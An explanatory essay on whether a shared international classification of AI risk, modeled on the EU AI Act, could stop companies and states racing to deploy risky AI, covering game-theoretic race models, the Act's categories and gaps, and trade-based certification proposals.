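# Whether an international standard of AI risk categories can stop a race to deploy high-risk models

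## What a race to deploy is and how shared risk categories might stop it

A proposed international standard of AI risk categories would have many countries write the same classification of AI systems into their laws. It would sort systems by the harm they could do and set rules for each category, from an outright ban to no duties at all. The proposal is modeled on the European Union's AI Act of 2024, which already sorts systems this way. Supporters hope that a worldwide version would stop a race to deploy, because no company or state would gain by releasing a dangerous system first if it faced the same restrictions everywhere.

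In a race to deploy, developers or states release AI systems earlier, or with less testing, than they would if their rivals also held back. For example, a company is racing if it would prefer to test a system for three months but settles for two weeks because a competitor is about to launch. A company that tests for two weeks because it thinks that is enough is not racing, though it may be careless and a regulator may have good reason to stop it.

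Companies feel pressure to race because caution can put them at a disadvantage. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), all then at the AI company OpenAI, write that responsible development includes being willing to delay a release until the developer has established that the system is safe. Delay hurts a developer if the first company to market wins the customers and gets scarce data and engineers before anyone else. The paper concedes that AI may offer no such first-mover advantage, since latecomers can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes. In that case, companies would have little reason to race.

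Competition does not have to make products less safe. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) gives the example of drug companies, which compete hard on speed but rarely skimp on trials, because regulators refuse untested drugs, courts award damages, and doctors prefer medicines with a record. This is probably the best precedent for risk categories, since an approval rule that binds every competitor removes the reward for skipping tests. It is much less clear whether this can work across borders, where no single regulator controls access to every market.

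Experts on AI risk take the race seriously. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 of them in late 2025 to rate 24 risks over five years. On average, they gave a 16.6% probability that competition pushing developers or states to release unsafe systems would cause catastrophic harm (for instance, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses) if existing practice continues. That figure summarises beliefs, not measured frequency, but it put competition among the five most severe risks on the list.

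### The parts of a shared standard

People who call for "common risk categories" may have quite different things in mind. A standard can supply up to four.

Shared risk categories are a set of common labels for AI systems. Governments might agree, for example, that software for sorting emergency patients is high-risk and that a recipe chatbot is not. Each label carries duties, such as tests before sale or human supervision in use. Verification means checking whether a developer ran the tests. Penalties for firms or states that break the rules can include fines, exclusion from a market and trade restrictions.

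Each of these can exist without the others. Two countries may share the label "high-risk" while one requires a year of trials and the other only a form, so a developer in a hurry can still deploy in the second. If nobody checks whether developers meet their duties, compliance is voluntary. The checks have to cover states as well as firms, because a government can copy the categories into its law and then not enforce them, to help its own companies.

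*The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) lists several obstacles to coordination on AI, which affect different parts of a standard. No world authority can impose penalties. Verification is difficult because developers can copy software and train models in secret. Risk categories are also hard to define in advance. A legal category must apply before a model's release to delay it, but what counts as a dangerous capability may be unclear until after someone has built the system.

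### Two games

What the competitors want determines how much of this apparatus a standard needs. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can show this with a simple model.

Suppose two companies have each finished a system that sorts emergency patients by urgency. Each can test its system for another six months or rush it to market now, and neither knows what the other will do. The table shows two versions of this situation. The numbers show how much each outcome is worth to a company, in the same unit as any fine.

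| Outcome | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game |
|---|---|---|
| Both test | 3 each | 4 each |
| One rushes, the other tests | rusher 4, tester 1 | rusher 3, tester 1 |
| Both rush | 2 each | 2 each |

In the prisoner's dilemma, two companies each choose whether to rush or test. If its rival tests, a company scores 4 by rushing and 3 by testing. If its rival rushes, it scores 2 by rushing and 1 by testing. Rushing scores 1 more whatever the rival does, so both companies rush and end up with 2 each, when they could have had 3 each if both had tested.

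Neither a legal high-risk label by itself nor a duty without enforcement changes the companies' incentives in this example. If hospitals refused to buy high-risk products without proof of testing, a company that rushed would lose sales because of the label. But the buyers would then be imposing a penalty, and Askell and her co-authors doubt that buyers of AI can judge safety well enough to do that.

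A rusher's expected penalty is the chance of detection multiplied by the size of the penalty. When it exceeds 1, rushing has a lower expected payoff than testing, whatever the rival does. If the chance of detection is 25%, the penalty must exceed 4, which is the lone rusher's entire payoff. The penalty must exceed 2 if the chance is 50%, and 10 if it is 10%. Poor verification therefore requires large penalties, which a government may be unwilling to impose on its own leading company.

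Between states, the only penalty for cheating may be that the race resumes. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models two countries that agree to pause the most advanced AI development and pay to monitor each other. In the paper's example, each country gets 2.5 if both hold back and 1.0 in an open race, while a country that secretly advances gets 3.2 if undetected. If it is caught, it gets 1.0, because the other country starts racing again. A detection chance of about 32% is enough to deter cheating, since a 32% chance of 1.0 and a 68% chance of 3.2 average out at 2.5. Gan chose these values for illustration, and different values would change the result. Monitoring must also cost less than the countries gain from restraint. In the example, doubling its cost rules out the agreement from the first day.

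Gan's deterrent does not work on a country that expects its rival to race anyway, because the only threat is that the rival will race. Mutual racing therefore remains a stable outcome even when the monitoring works. A fine on every country that rushes, regardless of what the others do, would remove that outcome, but somebody would need the power to collect it from states.

Measures other than fines can also change the payoffs in the table. Askell and her co-authors name five conditions that favour cooperation, four of which correspond to the payoffs: a small gain from rushing alone, a small loss from testing alone, a large shared benefit when everyone is careful and a large shared loss when nobody is. Verification can directly reduce the gain from rushing alone. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues that verified agreements may be more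 stable because a defector finds it hard to build up a long lead. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, model a self-enforcing bargain in which the leader shares some of its technical discoveries and the laggard, in return, stays away from one kind of technology.

The fifth condition is trust, which becomes important in the assurance game. In this game, a company that rushes alone gets 3, less than the 4 it would get if both companies tested. This may be because one badly tested triage tool would put hospitals off all such tools, or because the rusher would share the danger. Each company therefore wants to test if the other does, and its only worry is that it will test alone and get 1.

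If a company thinks its rival will test with probability *p*, testing is worth 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*), or 1 + 3*p*, and rushing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Testing is worth more once *p* is above one half. At a probability of 40% the company expects 2.2 from testing and 2.4 from rushing, so it rushes. At 60% it expects 2.8 and 2.6, so it tests. A change in what the company expects its rival to do can therefore change its choice, even if the product, the market and the law stay the same.

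In the assurance game, a credible common standard can be enough. It defines "tested" for both companies and gives each a reason to think that the other will comply. A standard that each expects the other to ignore does not change *p*. A weak penalty can also help. An expected fine of 0.5 would fail in the prisoner's dilemma, but here it lowers the trust that each company needs in the other from one half to one quarter.

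People disagree about which game AI developers are playing. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a test of how AI models behave in strategic situations, treats races in capability as a prisoner's dilemma and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt, also called the assurance game. The title of a post on the forum LessWrong, *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, disputes the usual view.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that can either pause or race towards superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all economically relevant work. Their choice depends on how they see the danger. The model assumes that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. If the states are nearly level and fear losing control of the technology less than they fear losing to each other, racing is the only stable outcome. As they come to see losing control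 as worse, the game can become one of trust, in which a mutual pause is also stable, and eventually one in which each state would pause whatever the other did. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) reaches a similar result for two countries that weigh the advantage of being first against the risks of haste.

Both papers concern AI more powerful than a hospital's triage software, which suggests the answer may differ by risk category. When a hiring tool makes mistakes, most of the harm falls on rejected applicants. Its maker risks little by rushing, which looks like the prisoner's dilemma. If a model could bring disaster on its own developer, that developer has a reason to hold back if others do. If that is right, a common standard could work on trust alone for the most extreme systems and still need heavy enforcement for fairly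 ordinary ones. However, developers may also have the most to gain from being first with the most extreme systems.

### What the formal race models add

The two-by-two table leaves out how many competitors there are, how much they know about each other and how risky the technology is. Three formal models add these factors, but each relies on strong assumptions.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI succeeds rather than causing a disaster. A disaster is worth 0 to every team. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *e* to each loser, where *e* is the enmity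 between teams, so at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

If no team knows its own capability or any other team's, each chooses a safety level of μ/(*en*), or full safety where that fraction exceeds 1. With μ and *e* both at 1, two teams choose a safety level of one half, and disaster follows half the time. With five teams, disaster follows 80% of the time. If the enmity between two teams is halved, both choose full safety and the risk disappears.

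Surprisingly, when the same two hostile teams can see each other's capabilities, the model's probability of disaster rises from one half to two thirds, because a leader who sees a close rival cuts its precautions. This complicates verification. Inspectors who confirm that a company ran its tests build trust, but they may intensify the race if they also publish how strong its system is. However, the model includes no regulator and treats the race as a single sprint, so it supports little more than a warning about what to disclose.

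In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) ask when regulation helps. In their model, competitors either follow safety procedures or ignore them. Those who ignore them move *s* times as fast but run a risk *p*ᵣ of a setback that wipes out their gains. Competitors tend to imitate whoever is doing well.

Suppose the race is short and the final prize is much larger than any earnings along the way. If everyone cuts corners on safety, they all progress *s* times as fast as they would if careful, but each loses the proceeds with probability *p*ᵣ. The group therefore does better if everyone is careful when *s*(1 − *p*ᵣ) is below 1, or equivalently when *p*ᵣ exceeds 1 − 1/*s*. But a corner-cutter also takes the whole prize when it races a careful rival, so careful behaviour spreads by itself only when *p*ᵣ exceeds 1 − 1/(3*s*). If cutting corners makes progress 1.5 times as fast,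 the two thresholds are 0.33 and 0.78.

Regulation is useful when the risk is between 0.33 and 0.78, a range Han and his co-authors call the dilemma zone. Above 0.78 the danger already makes competitors careful, and below 0.33 the progress lost to a safety rule outweighs the harm it prevents. The zone widens as the number of competitors grows. In a long race, where earnings along the way outweigh the final prize, the outcome depends heavily on the chance that unsafe development is detected, and under some conditions welfare would rise if developers took more risks.

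This is a reasonable argument for having categories instead of one rule for all AI, since categories can put duties where they do some good. But the model doesn't fit legal categories exactly, because its setback falls on the developer or, in an extension, on its fellow competitors, while a legal category usually depends on harm to other people. A system can be very dangerous for patients and nearly riskless for the company that sells it. The model's upper zone, where developers become careful of their own accord, would not protect those patients.

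The third model is closest to the present question because it deals with deployment by rival states. In *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe assume that a state can use a risky technology at once or wait until it understands the technology better, and that a disaster would harm both sides. When the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the laggard (the state that is behind) is far behind, the laggard waits unless it catches up. When hostility is high and the laggard is fairly capable, it deploys a system it does not yet understand. A standard that binds only the leading developers would therefore not cover a likely source of reckless releases.

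In the same model, if states are holding back their riskiest technologies because of the danger, a partial improvement in safety can tempt them to deploy. This effect, called risk compensation, can cancel or even reverse the benefit of the improvement. Testing requirements that make a dangerous system somewhat safer could have this effect, although a ban that states obey would not.

### What would count as success

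A shared standard works only if risky systems are deployed less often, or later, worldwide and not just in the country that regulates them. Suppose a developer plans to launch a system in twenty countries in March, and a new rule in one of them leads it to delay the launch there until September. Officials in that country can point to a six-month delay, but the system still launches in the other nineteen in March, and competitors feel the same pressure to respond.

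The rule may still be worth having. If the harm falls where people use the system, as with a faulty triage tool, the country has protected its own patients for six months, but it has not slowed the race. Worse, the developer may respond by launching somewhere it would otherwise have skipped. This is diversion, meaning deployment that a rule moves to another country instead of preventing. A standard with the same duties everywhere is supposed to prevent diversion, but a single large country could be enough to make it possible again by staying outside the standard, or by using the same labels without properly enforcing the duties. EU rules may also spread without any treaty, if companies find it simpler to follow them everywhere.

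Gan's model includes a starker version of the problem, which concerns the pace of development rather than where models are released. A leading country limits its monthly risk while a follower, six months behind, keeps racing. The leader becomes less likely to cause a catastrophe, but the world's overall risk of one rises because the follower can now catch up when the technology is at its most dangerous.

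A delayed release is evidence that a standard works only if the system would have come out sooner without the standard. Companies also postpone products because the software does not work, they lack computing capacity or the marketing department wants a better date. Developers know the reasons best, but they have their own motives for blaming or crediting a regulator.

Finally, a developer can use a new model inside the company, to write software or help design its successor, long before any customer sees it. In Gan's model, danger comes from using a capable AI system and from training a stronger one, and neither requires a public launch. A duty that begins at the point of sale doesn't cover these activities. It might even prolong them, if a company keeps its best model in-house during the months an approval takes and gains on its rivals in that time. A later launch helps prevent harms from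 public use, such as fraud by customers or bad medical advice, but it doesn't protect against an accident inside the laboratory. A standard meant to prevent such an accident would have to attach its duties to training and internal use.

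## The EU AI Act: the categories proposed as a model for the world

The AI Act is a European Union regulation, so it applies directly in all 27 member states. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its rules take effect in stages until August 2028. It is the obvious model for a worldwide standard because it already has labels, duties, checks and penalties, the four parts such a standard could supply.

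The Act mostly sorts AI by what people use it for. The same image-recognition software can be unregulated when it grades fruit and high-risk when it identifies faces. According to the European Commission's *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems*, the classification depends on the system's intended purpose, which the provider specifies. A provider develops a system, or has someone develop it, and offers it under its own name. A deployer uses the system in its work. If a software firm makes a tool for screening CVs and a bank uses it to hire staff, the firm is the provider and the bank is the deployer.

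### From banned uses to unregulated ones

The strictest category is prohibited practices, and the European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists nine. Nobody in the EU may use AI to manipulate people into harmful decisions, or to exploit weaknesses due to age, disability or poverty. Social scoring, in which an organisation rates people on their behaviour and then treats them unfairly because of the score, is also illegal. So is predicting that someone will commit a crime purely from their profile or personality. Four of the bans concern faces and bodies: scraping photographs to build face databases, reading emotions at work or in schools, inferring traits such as race or sexuality from biometric data, and live facial recognition by police in public places. Police may still use live facial recognition in some cases, such as searching for a kidnapping victim. The ninth ban, on "nudification"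 apps and AI-generated child sexual abuse material, took effect on 2 December 2026.

High-risk systems are legal but subject to heavy regulatory obligations. A system can be classified as high-risk under product safety law or because its use is on a list of sensitive uses.

To count as high-risk through the product route, an AI system must be a safety component of a product that certain EU laws regulate, or be such a product itself, and those laws must require an outside body to assess the product before sale. AI that steers a surgical robot can qualify, but software that only makes the robot more convenient to use does not, unless its failure would endanger someone. For some products, such as aircraft, the Act leaves nearly all the detail to safety laws specific to the industry, and lawmakers moved machinery into this group in 2026.

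The list of sensitive uses covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit, law enforcement, migration, and the administration of justice and democratic processes. It includes software that scores exams and software that decides who can get a loan.

A system with a listed use can fall outside the high-risk category if it poses no significant risk of harm. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, lists four situations where this applies: the system performs a narrow procedural task, improves work a human has already finished, flags departures from earlier decisions without replacing human judgement, or prepares material for someone else's assessment. The exception never covers profiling, which means automatically evaluating a person's characteristics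 or behaviour. The provider decides for itself whether the exception applies. It must write down its reasons before release, which officials can later request, and register the system in an EU database.

For some other systems, the Act imposes only transparency duties. People must be able to tell that they are talking to a chatbot, and providers of image or text generators must mark the output as artificial. These duties can also apply to high-risk systems. The Act sets no category-specific duties for the remaining systems, such as spam filters and recipe suggestions, but companies must still help their staff understand the AI they use.

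### A separate track for general-purpose models

Large language models are hard to classify by use, because customers can use the same model to write poems, screen job applicants or look for flaws in software. The Commission's 2021 proposal had no chapter on them. The Parliament and the member states' governments added one during the negotiations, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), an implementation timeline that its research service updated in October 2026.

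The strictest rules in that chapter apply to general-purpose models with systemic risk, whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Capability is hard to measure, so the Act uses training compute as a proxy. It presumes that a model is in this class if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), which are elementary calculations such as multiplying two numbers. Ten thousand chips, each performing 10^15 of these operations per second, would reach the threshold in about 12 days.

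Developers of these models must evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattack. A voluntary code of practice describes ways to comply. The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers who ignore them. The duties do not require developers to get official permission before releasing a model.

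Compute is a useful measure because a developer can estimate it before training begins, when there is no finished model to test. That partly solves the problem of defining risk categories in advance. But compute is a crude measure of risk. A smaller model with better data or training methods can be just as dangerous as a larger one, and a fixed threshold covers more models as chips become cheaper. The Commission can change the threshold or add other criteria.

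### Duties, checks and fines

The provider of a high-risk system must identify the foreseeable risks, including those from misuse, and reduce them until the remaining risk is acceptable. Before release, the provider must test the system against metrics and thresholds it set in advance. The training data must be representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. The provider must also write technical documentation, make human oversight possible, and monitor the system after sale.

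The Act sets no minimum testing period and no numerical level of safety. Two companies with similar hiring tools could choose different thresholds and both believe they comply, and a company in a hurry has a reason to choose easy ones. Harmonised standards, the European technical standards that give a presumption of compliance, could narrow this freedom by defining adequate testing.

Providers mostly carry out their own conformity assessments, which check that a system meets the requirements. Among the eight sensitive areas, only biometrics can currently require an outside assessor, according to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act. For regulated products, the procedure depends on existing product law. The amendment confirms that adding AI to a product does not by itself oblige the manufacturer to hire an outside assessor, if product law allows the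 manufacturer to rely on harmonised standards instead.

Officials usually get involved after a system is released. National authorities supervise most systems, while the AI Office, which is part of the Commission, supervises general-purpose models and most systems that a company builds on its own model. The office can inspect premises, copy records and order a company to give it access to a system. However, the amendment lets it enter business premises only within the EU. If a company's laboratories are in California, the office has to rely on documents, remote access and what the company tells it.

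Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)*, a copy of the consolidated law, gives the maximum fines. The percentages in the table are of worldwide annual turnover. For large companies, the limit is the higher of the two figures.

| Category | Main duty | Who checks before release | Maximum fine | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practice | Do not sell or use | Nobody | €35 million or 7% | February 2025; ninth ban December 2026 |
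| High-risk, listed use | Manage risks, test, document, allow human oversight | Provider; for some biometrics an outside body | €15 million or 3% | December 2027 |
| High-risk, regulated product | The same, alongside product law | Depends on product law | €15 million or 3% | August 2028 |
| Transparency | Disclose or mark AI | Nobody | €15 million or 3% | August 2026 |
| Everything else | None specific to the category | Nobody | None specific to the category | – |
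| General-purpose model with systemic risk | Evaluate, reduce risks, report incidents, secure | Developer | €15 million or 3% | Duties August 2025; fines August 2026 |

These fines are large but may not deter companies. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could pay up to €300 million for breaking its high-risk duties. If it saw a 10% chance that officials would catch it and impose the maximum, its expected fine would be €30 million. A few months' lead in a big market could easily be worth more. But officials can also take a system off the market, which would end the lead.

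### Three systems, step by step

A tool that ranks job applicants by their CVs is an AI system under the Act, because it infers from its input how to produce a ranking. It is not a prohibited practice, though it probably would be if it also inferred applicants' emotions from video interviews. Employment is on the Act's list of sensitive areas, and the Commission gives CV-sorting software as an example. The exception for minor tasks does not cover profiling, which includes ranking people by their characteristics, but it might cover a program that only converted CVs to a single format. The ranking tool is therefore high-risk, and from 2 December 2027 its provider must meet the full set of duties and check its own compliance.

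A shop's chatbot that tells customers where their parcels are is neither prohibited nor high-risk, because this use is not on the Act's lists and the chatbot is not a safety component. The main requirement is to let people know that they are talking to a machine. If a bank adapted the same chatbot to decide who gets a loan, the chatbot would become high-risk, even if the software had barely changed.

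Suppose an American company trains a model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP and offers it in Europe. The model by itself has no single intended purpose, so it doesn't clearly fit any of the four categories. It does fall under the separate track, where the Act presumes systemic risk because the model is above the threshold. When the company turns the model into a public assistant, the assistant is an AI system and has transparency duties like those of the shop's chatbot. If an employer then adapts the assistant to rank applicants, the employer becomes the provider of a high-risk system. The American company must help the employer with documents and technical access, unless the company has clearly ruled out high-risk uses.

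The hiring tool therefore faces more detailed requirements before release than the model that powers it. This is reasonable if the aim is to protect job applicants. But the fiercest competition is between developers of frontier models, and only the separate chapter on general-purpose models covers the models themselves. A country that copied the four categories without that chapter would have rules for hiring software, exam scoring and medical devices, and those rules would barely affect that competition.

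### What the Act leaves out

The Act does not apply to AI that a government or company supplies or uses exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. If an army and the public both use a model, the Act still covers its civilian uses. Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* warns that the law is unclear about where national security ends and public security begins. An international standard with the same exclusion would do nothing about a race between states to field military AI.

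Research, testing and development before release are also exempt, apart from tests in real-world conditions. Lawyers disagree about whether this leaves companies free to use an unreleased model internally. In *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, Pistillo (2025) sets out four readings of the law that would cover internal use and tests them against the objections. The definition of "putting into service" supports covering internal use, since it includes supplying a system "for own use in the Union", but the research exemptions count against this reading. Even on the broad reading, a California laboratory that uses its new model only there is not using it in the Union, though the Act might still apply if someone in Europe used the output.

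The Act leaves a similar gap for exports, so firms could divert banned systems to buyers outside the EU. It bans selling certain systems, putting them into service and using them, but it defines the first two as acts within the EU. If a firm in Lyon builds a social-scoring system and sells it only to a government on another continent, the ban as worded does not cover that sale as long as nobody uses the system or its output in the EU, although export controls or other laws might. The ban would be more likely to apply if the firm ran the system from Lyon itself, because the Act covers deployers located in the EU.

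### How reliably can anyone sort AI systems?

A company can only expect its rivals to follow the same rules if it knows which rules apply to them. The best early test suggests that this would often be unclear. *AI Act* (2023), a study by appliedAI, a German initiative that promotes the use of AI, classified more than 100 systems that companies use in functions such as marketing and production. It found that 18% were high-risk, 42% were low-risk and 40% were unclear, so the true share of high-risk systems could be anywhere from 18% to 58%. The unclear cases were mainly in critical infrastructure, employment and law enforcement.

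That result is probably too pessimistic for the law as it stands. The researchers worked from drafts written before lawmakers settled the exception for minor tasks. The appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Risk Classification Database*, which publishes the data, also notes that most of the systems are industrial, that Germany is overrepresented, and that some classifications are unclear only because the descriptions lack detail.

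*Risky Business or Safe Bets* (2026), a larger study of the final law by the appliedAI Institute for Europe, did better. Researchers collected 2,451 uses of AI from the websites and product materials of 628 German startups, sorted them with a language model, and had legal experts review the results. They failed to classify 69 startups, or 11%. Of the other 559, 25.4% had at least one high-risk use, 26.3% had transparency duties at most, and 48.3% were low-risk. None had a prohibited use.

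Many hard cases depend on context that a product description leaves out. Software that predicts when a machine will break down may be low-risk in a factory but high-risk in a wind turbine, which is critical infrastructure. A program that plans shifts from expected customer numbers may be low-risk, but can become high-risk if it uses the characteristics of individual workers.

The institute concludes that the Commission's 2021 forecast that 5–15% of AI applications would be high-risk does not hold for German startups. This doesn't quite follow, because the forecast counted applications, while the study counted each startup by its riskiest use, and the startups had about four uses each. If 7% of all uses were high-risk and spread at random, about 25% of startups with four uses would have at least one high-risk use. A startup's products tend to resemble each other, so the real share of high-risk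 uses is probably above 7%, but it could still be within the forecast. The study also ignored the exception for minor tasks, which makes its high-risk figure too high.

The share matters because compliance is expensive for small companies. Studies for the Commission in 2021 estimated that a firm of 50 people would spend €216,000 to €319,000 on compliance for one product in the first year. In the German sample, median total funding was between €1.4 million and €2.4 million, depending on the risk category, so compliance could take roughly a tenth to a fifth of what a typical startup has raised, though a startup with 50 staff has probably raised more than the median. These estimates predate the final text, and the institute calls the cost difficult to estimate. For a company that spends billions on training models, such sums are too small to change a launch date.

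Neither study tested whether officials in different countries would put the same system in the same category, and an international standard needs that agreement most. Guidance from the Commission should help. It was due by 2 February 2026, but the Commission published only a draft that May, open for comment until 23 June, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026).

### Are the categories really about risk?

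Some legal scholars have a more basic objection to how the Act classifies risk. The Act defines risk as the combination of a harm's likelihood and severity, but nobody calculates either for an individual system. Lawmakers instead fixed a list of uses in advance, and the critics say they never published the evidence or method behind it. It can look odd that autonomous weapons are outside the Act while a tool that finds duplicate records in a sensitive area starts out as high-risk, and its provider has to document why it is harmless. The critics also see the 10^25 threshold as a political compromise.

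Critics also complain that the Act pays too little attention to benefits. An opaque diagnostic system may be more accurate than one whose reasoning doctors can follow. EU law on medical devices lets manufacturers justify a risk by showing that the benefits outweigh it, but it is unclear whether the AI Act allows the same justification.

The same critics think most of this can be fixed without a new law. The Commission can issue guidelines, add or remove listed uses and revise the compute threshold, while standards can adapt the duties to the actual danger. But the Commission can add new uses only within the eight existing areas, and it cannot lift the military exclusion. A worldwide standard would need a body with similar powers, or governments would have to negotiate every update.

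To stop a race, though, it may matter more that the categories are predictable than that they closely fit the risk. Competitors need to know in advance that the same duty will apply to all of them. A compute threshold makes this fairly clear, even if it is a poor measure of danger. Case-by-case assessment might track danger better, but it would give each company more room to argue that its own system belongs in a lower category, and more reason to suspect that its rivals are doing the same.

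### Why the high-risk duties start late

The duties for listed high-risk uses were due to start on 2 August 2026. An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, moved that date to 2 December 2027. It also moved the start of the duties for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

The official reason, given in the European Union amendment, is that late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities would have made compliance unexpectedly costly. The record supports this. In May 2023 the Commission asked Europe's standards organisations to produce the high-risk standards by April 2025. They missed that deadline and an extended one of August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one harmonised standard, on quality management, and the rest were still in development, according to the European Parliament timeline.

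Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, puts more weight on politics. She points to the language around the amendment, such as "simplification" and "protecting Europe's competitiveness", which echoes Mario Draghi's report on the EU's economic weakness. On this view, Europe feared falling behind. Raposo considers the original duties excessive, and she objects that the amendment left them largely unchanged and only gave Brussels more time.

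Unfinished standards explain the timing better, but they don't explain why the amendment also moved machinery out of the Act's main regime, narrowed the definition of a safety component and simplified paperwork for mid-sized companies. Those changes fit a wish to help European industry. Fear of losing the race to build frontier models fits less well, because lawmakers left the rules for those models in force, added a ban and gave the AI Office stronger powers. The most likely explanation is that the standards were late and worries about competitiveness made a delay easier to accept. Whatever the reason, two years after the categories became law, most of the duties attached to them had not begun.

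The delay may also encourage some companies to launch sooner. If a provider lawfully puts a high-risk system on the EU market before the new date, it can keep selling the same model without meeting the duties, as long as it does not significantly change the design. Systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A company with a hiring tool almost ready in the autumn of 2027 could avoid the conformity assessment by launching in November instead of January. It is hard to predict how many will do this, because software that needs frequent redesign would soon lose the exemption.

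## Proposals for one international classification

The AI Act will govern only the systems that companies sell or use in the EU, however strict it becomes. Supporters of a universal standard argue that the Act therefore leaves Europe exposed to other countries' mistakes and does little to slow the race to deploy high-risk models.

Many harms from AI cross borders. A trained model is a file that anyone with access can copy exactly, and running it takes far less computing power than training it. Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) warn in *International Governance of Civilian AI* that criminals could use a model from one country to send phishing emails to people in any other, and that terrorists could release a pathogen far from where an AI system helped design it. No government can prevent such harms by regulating only its own companies.

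Companies can also do their riskiest work where the rules are loosest, for example by training a model in one country, renting computers in another and selling to customers in a third. This gives a government that hopes to attract AI companies, or to help its own, a reason to relax its rules. If other governments respond by relaxing theirs, regulators end up in a race to the bottom.

A common rule would remove the advantage of lax regulation. If every country fined companies for skipping the same tests, a company would gain nothing by moving to another country. Companies under strict rules may lobby for a common rule. Trager and colleagues suggest that American industry supported the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, partly because it wanted competitors to face the same rules. AI companies also share a reputation, so an accident at one could hurt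 the others. The accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima hurt nuclear power around the world, including in countries whose own reactors had never failed.

These arguments are much stronger for some systems than for others. If exam-scoring software makes mistakes, it mostly harms students in the country that uses it, and that country can protect them by applying its rules to imports, as the EU does. Those rules can't protect it from a pathogen. Trager and his co-authors propose a common minimum for threats to public safety, and countries could set stricter rules. They don't want identical rules for everything, because societies differ on matters such as privacy.

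### Trade restrictions that make states join

Trager and colleagues propose a new International AI Organization that would certify states and leave them to regulate companies, an approach called jurisdictional certification. Its members would agree on minimum standards, and the organisation would check whether each country had written them into law and could enforce them. Members would then restrict trade with countries that failed the check.

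The idea comes from aviation and shipping. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a United Nations agency, audits how well governments oversee their airlines and publishes the results, but it can't ground planes. The US aviation regulator can stop a country's airlines from operating in the United States if it decides that the country's oversight falls short of the international standards. China and the EU have related policies. The International Maritime Organization also audits states without punishing them, but other countries can refuse entry to ships from a state that breaks the organization's rules, or detain them in port.

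Members would ban imports of goods whose supply chains included any AI from uncertified countries. They could also refuse to export specialised chips and other inputs to those countries.

How strongly these bans would deter lax rules depends on which countries join. Suppose a country's AI companies make a share *m* of their sales in certified states, and lax rules would raise their other sales by a proportion *g*. If the country loses access to the certified markets, lax rules increase its companies' total sales only when (1 − *m*)(1 + *g*) is above 1, so *g* must exceed *m*/(1 − *m*). If 60% of sales are in certified states, lax rules would have to raise the other sales by more than 150%, but if only 10% are, a rise of just over 11% would be enough.

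Trager, Kreps and Harack, in *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, think that a few major players could start the organisation and draw in others through their trade policies. The first members would therefore need large markets. Trade pressure could plausibly draw in countries that depend on exports, but a country with a huge home market could afford to stay out.

Countries also have to be willing to impose the penalty, and they often leave this to others because punishing a trading partner is expensive. Trager and colleagues would make enforcing the trade bans a condition of certification, so that a member that refused could lose its own certificate. But if one key market left, others might follow and the arrangement could collapse.

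There is some evidence that trade penalties work. Trager and colleagues cite a review by Steven Hoffman and co-authors, *International Treaties Have Mostly Failed to Produce Their Intended Effects* (2022), which found that treaties with trade or finance provisions are the most likely to succeed. They also point to civil aviation accidents, which fell from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019 although passenger numbers rose many thousandfold. But aircraft technology also improved enormously, and Trager and colleagues give national regulators, airlines and airports much of the credit. They also use the Financial Action Task Force as a model, which lists countries with weak controls on money laundering. Compliance with its recommendations rose from 36% of countries in 2012 to 76% in 2022. It is hard to tell whether money laundering fell, so this shows only that countries can be pushed into adopting rules.

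AI is also harder to stop at a border than an aircraft, and Trager and colleagues accept that software is harder to control than physical goods. A company can offer a model over the internet, and a manufacturer can use an uncertified model to design a car part that carries no trace of it. The export ban looks more practical because chips are physical objects and few companies make the most advanced ones. Trager and colleagues argue that trade law would allow both bans, since governments may restrict trade to protect life, health or essential security if they don't discriminate arbitrarily. Lawyers still debate how far existing trade agreements cover AI.

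Trager and colleagues describe three licences as an example of what states might have to enforce. Developers would need the first for any model trained with more than perhaps 10^24 FLOP, and would have to give the regulator details of the project before they built it. AI firms that train large models would need the second. Data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips would need the third, and could not rent computing power to unlicensed firms. Because these duties begin before training, they would cover a model that a company uses only internally, which the AI Act might not.

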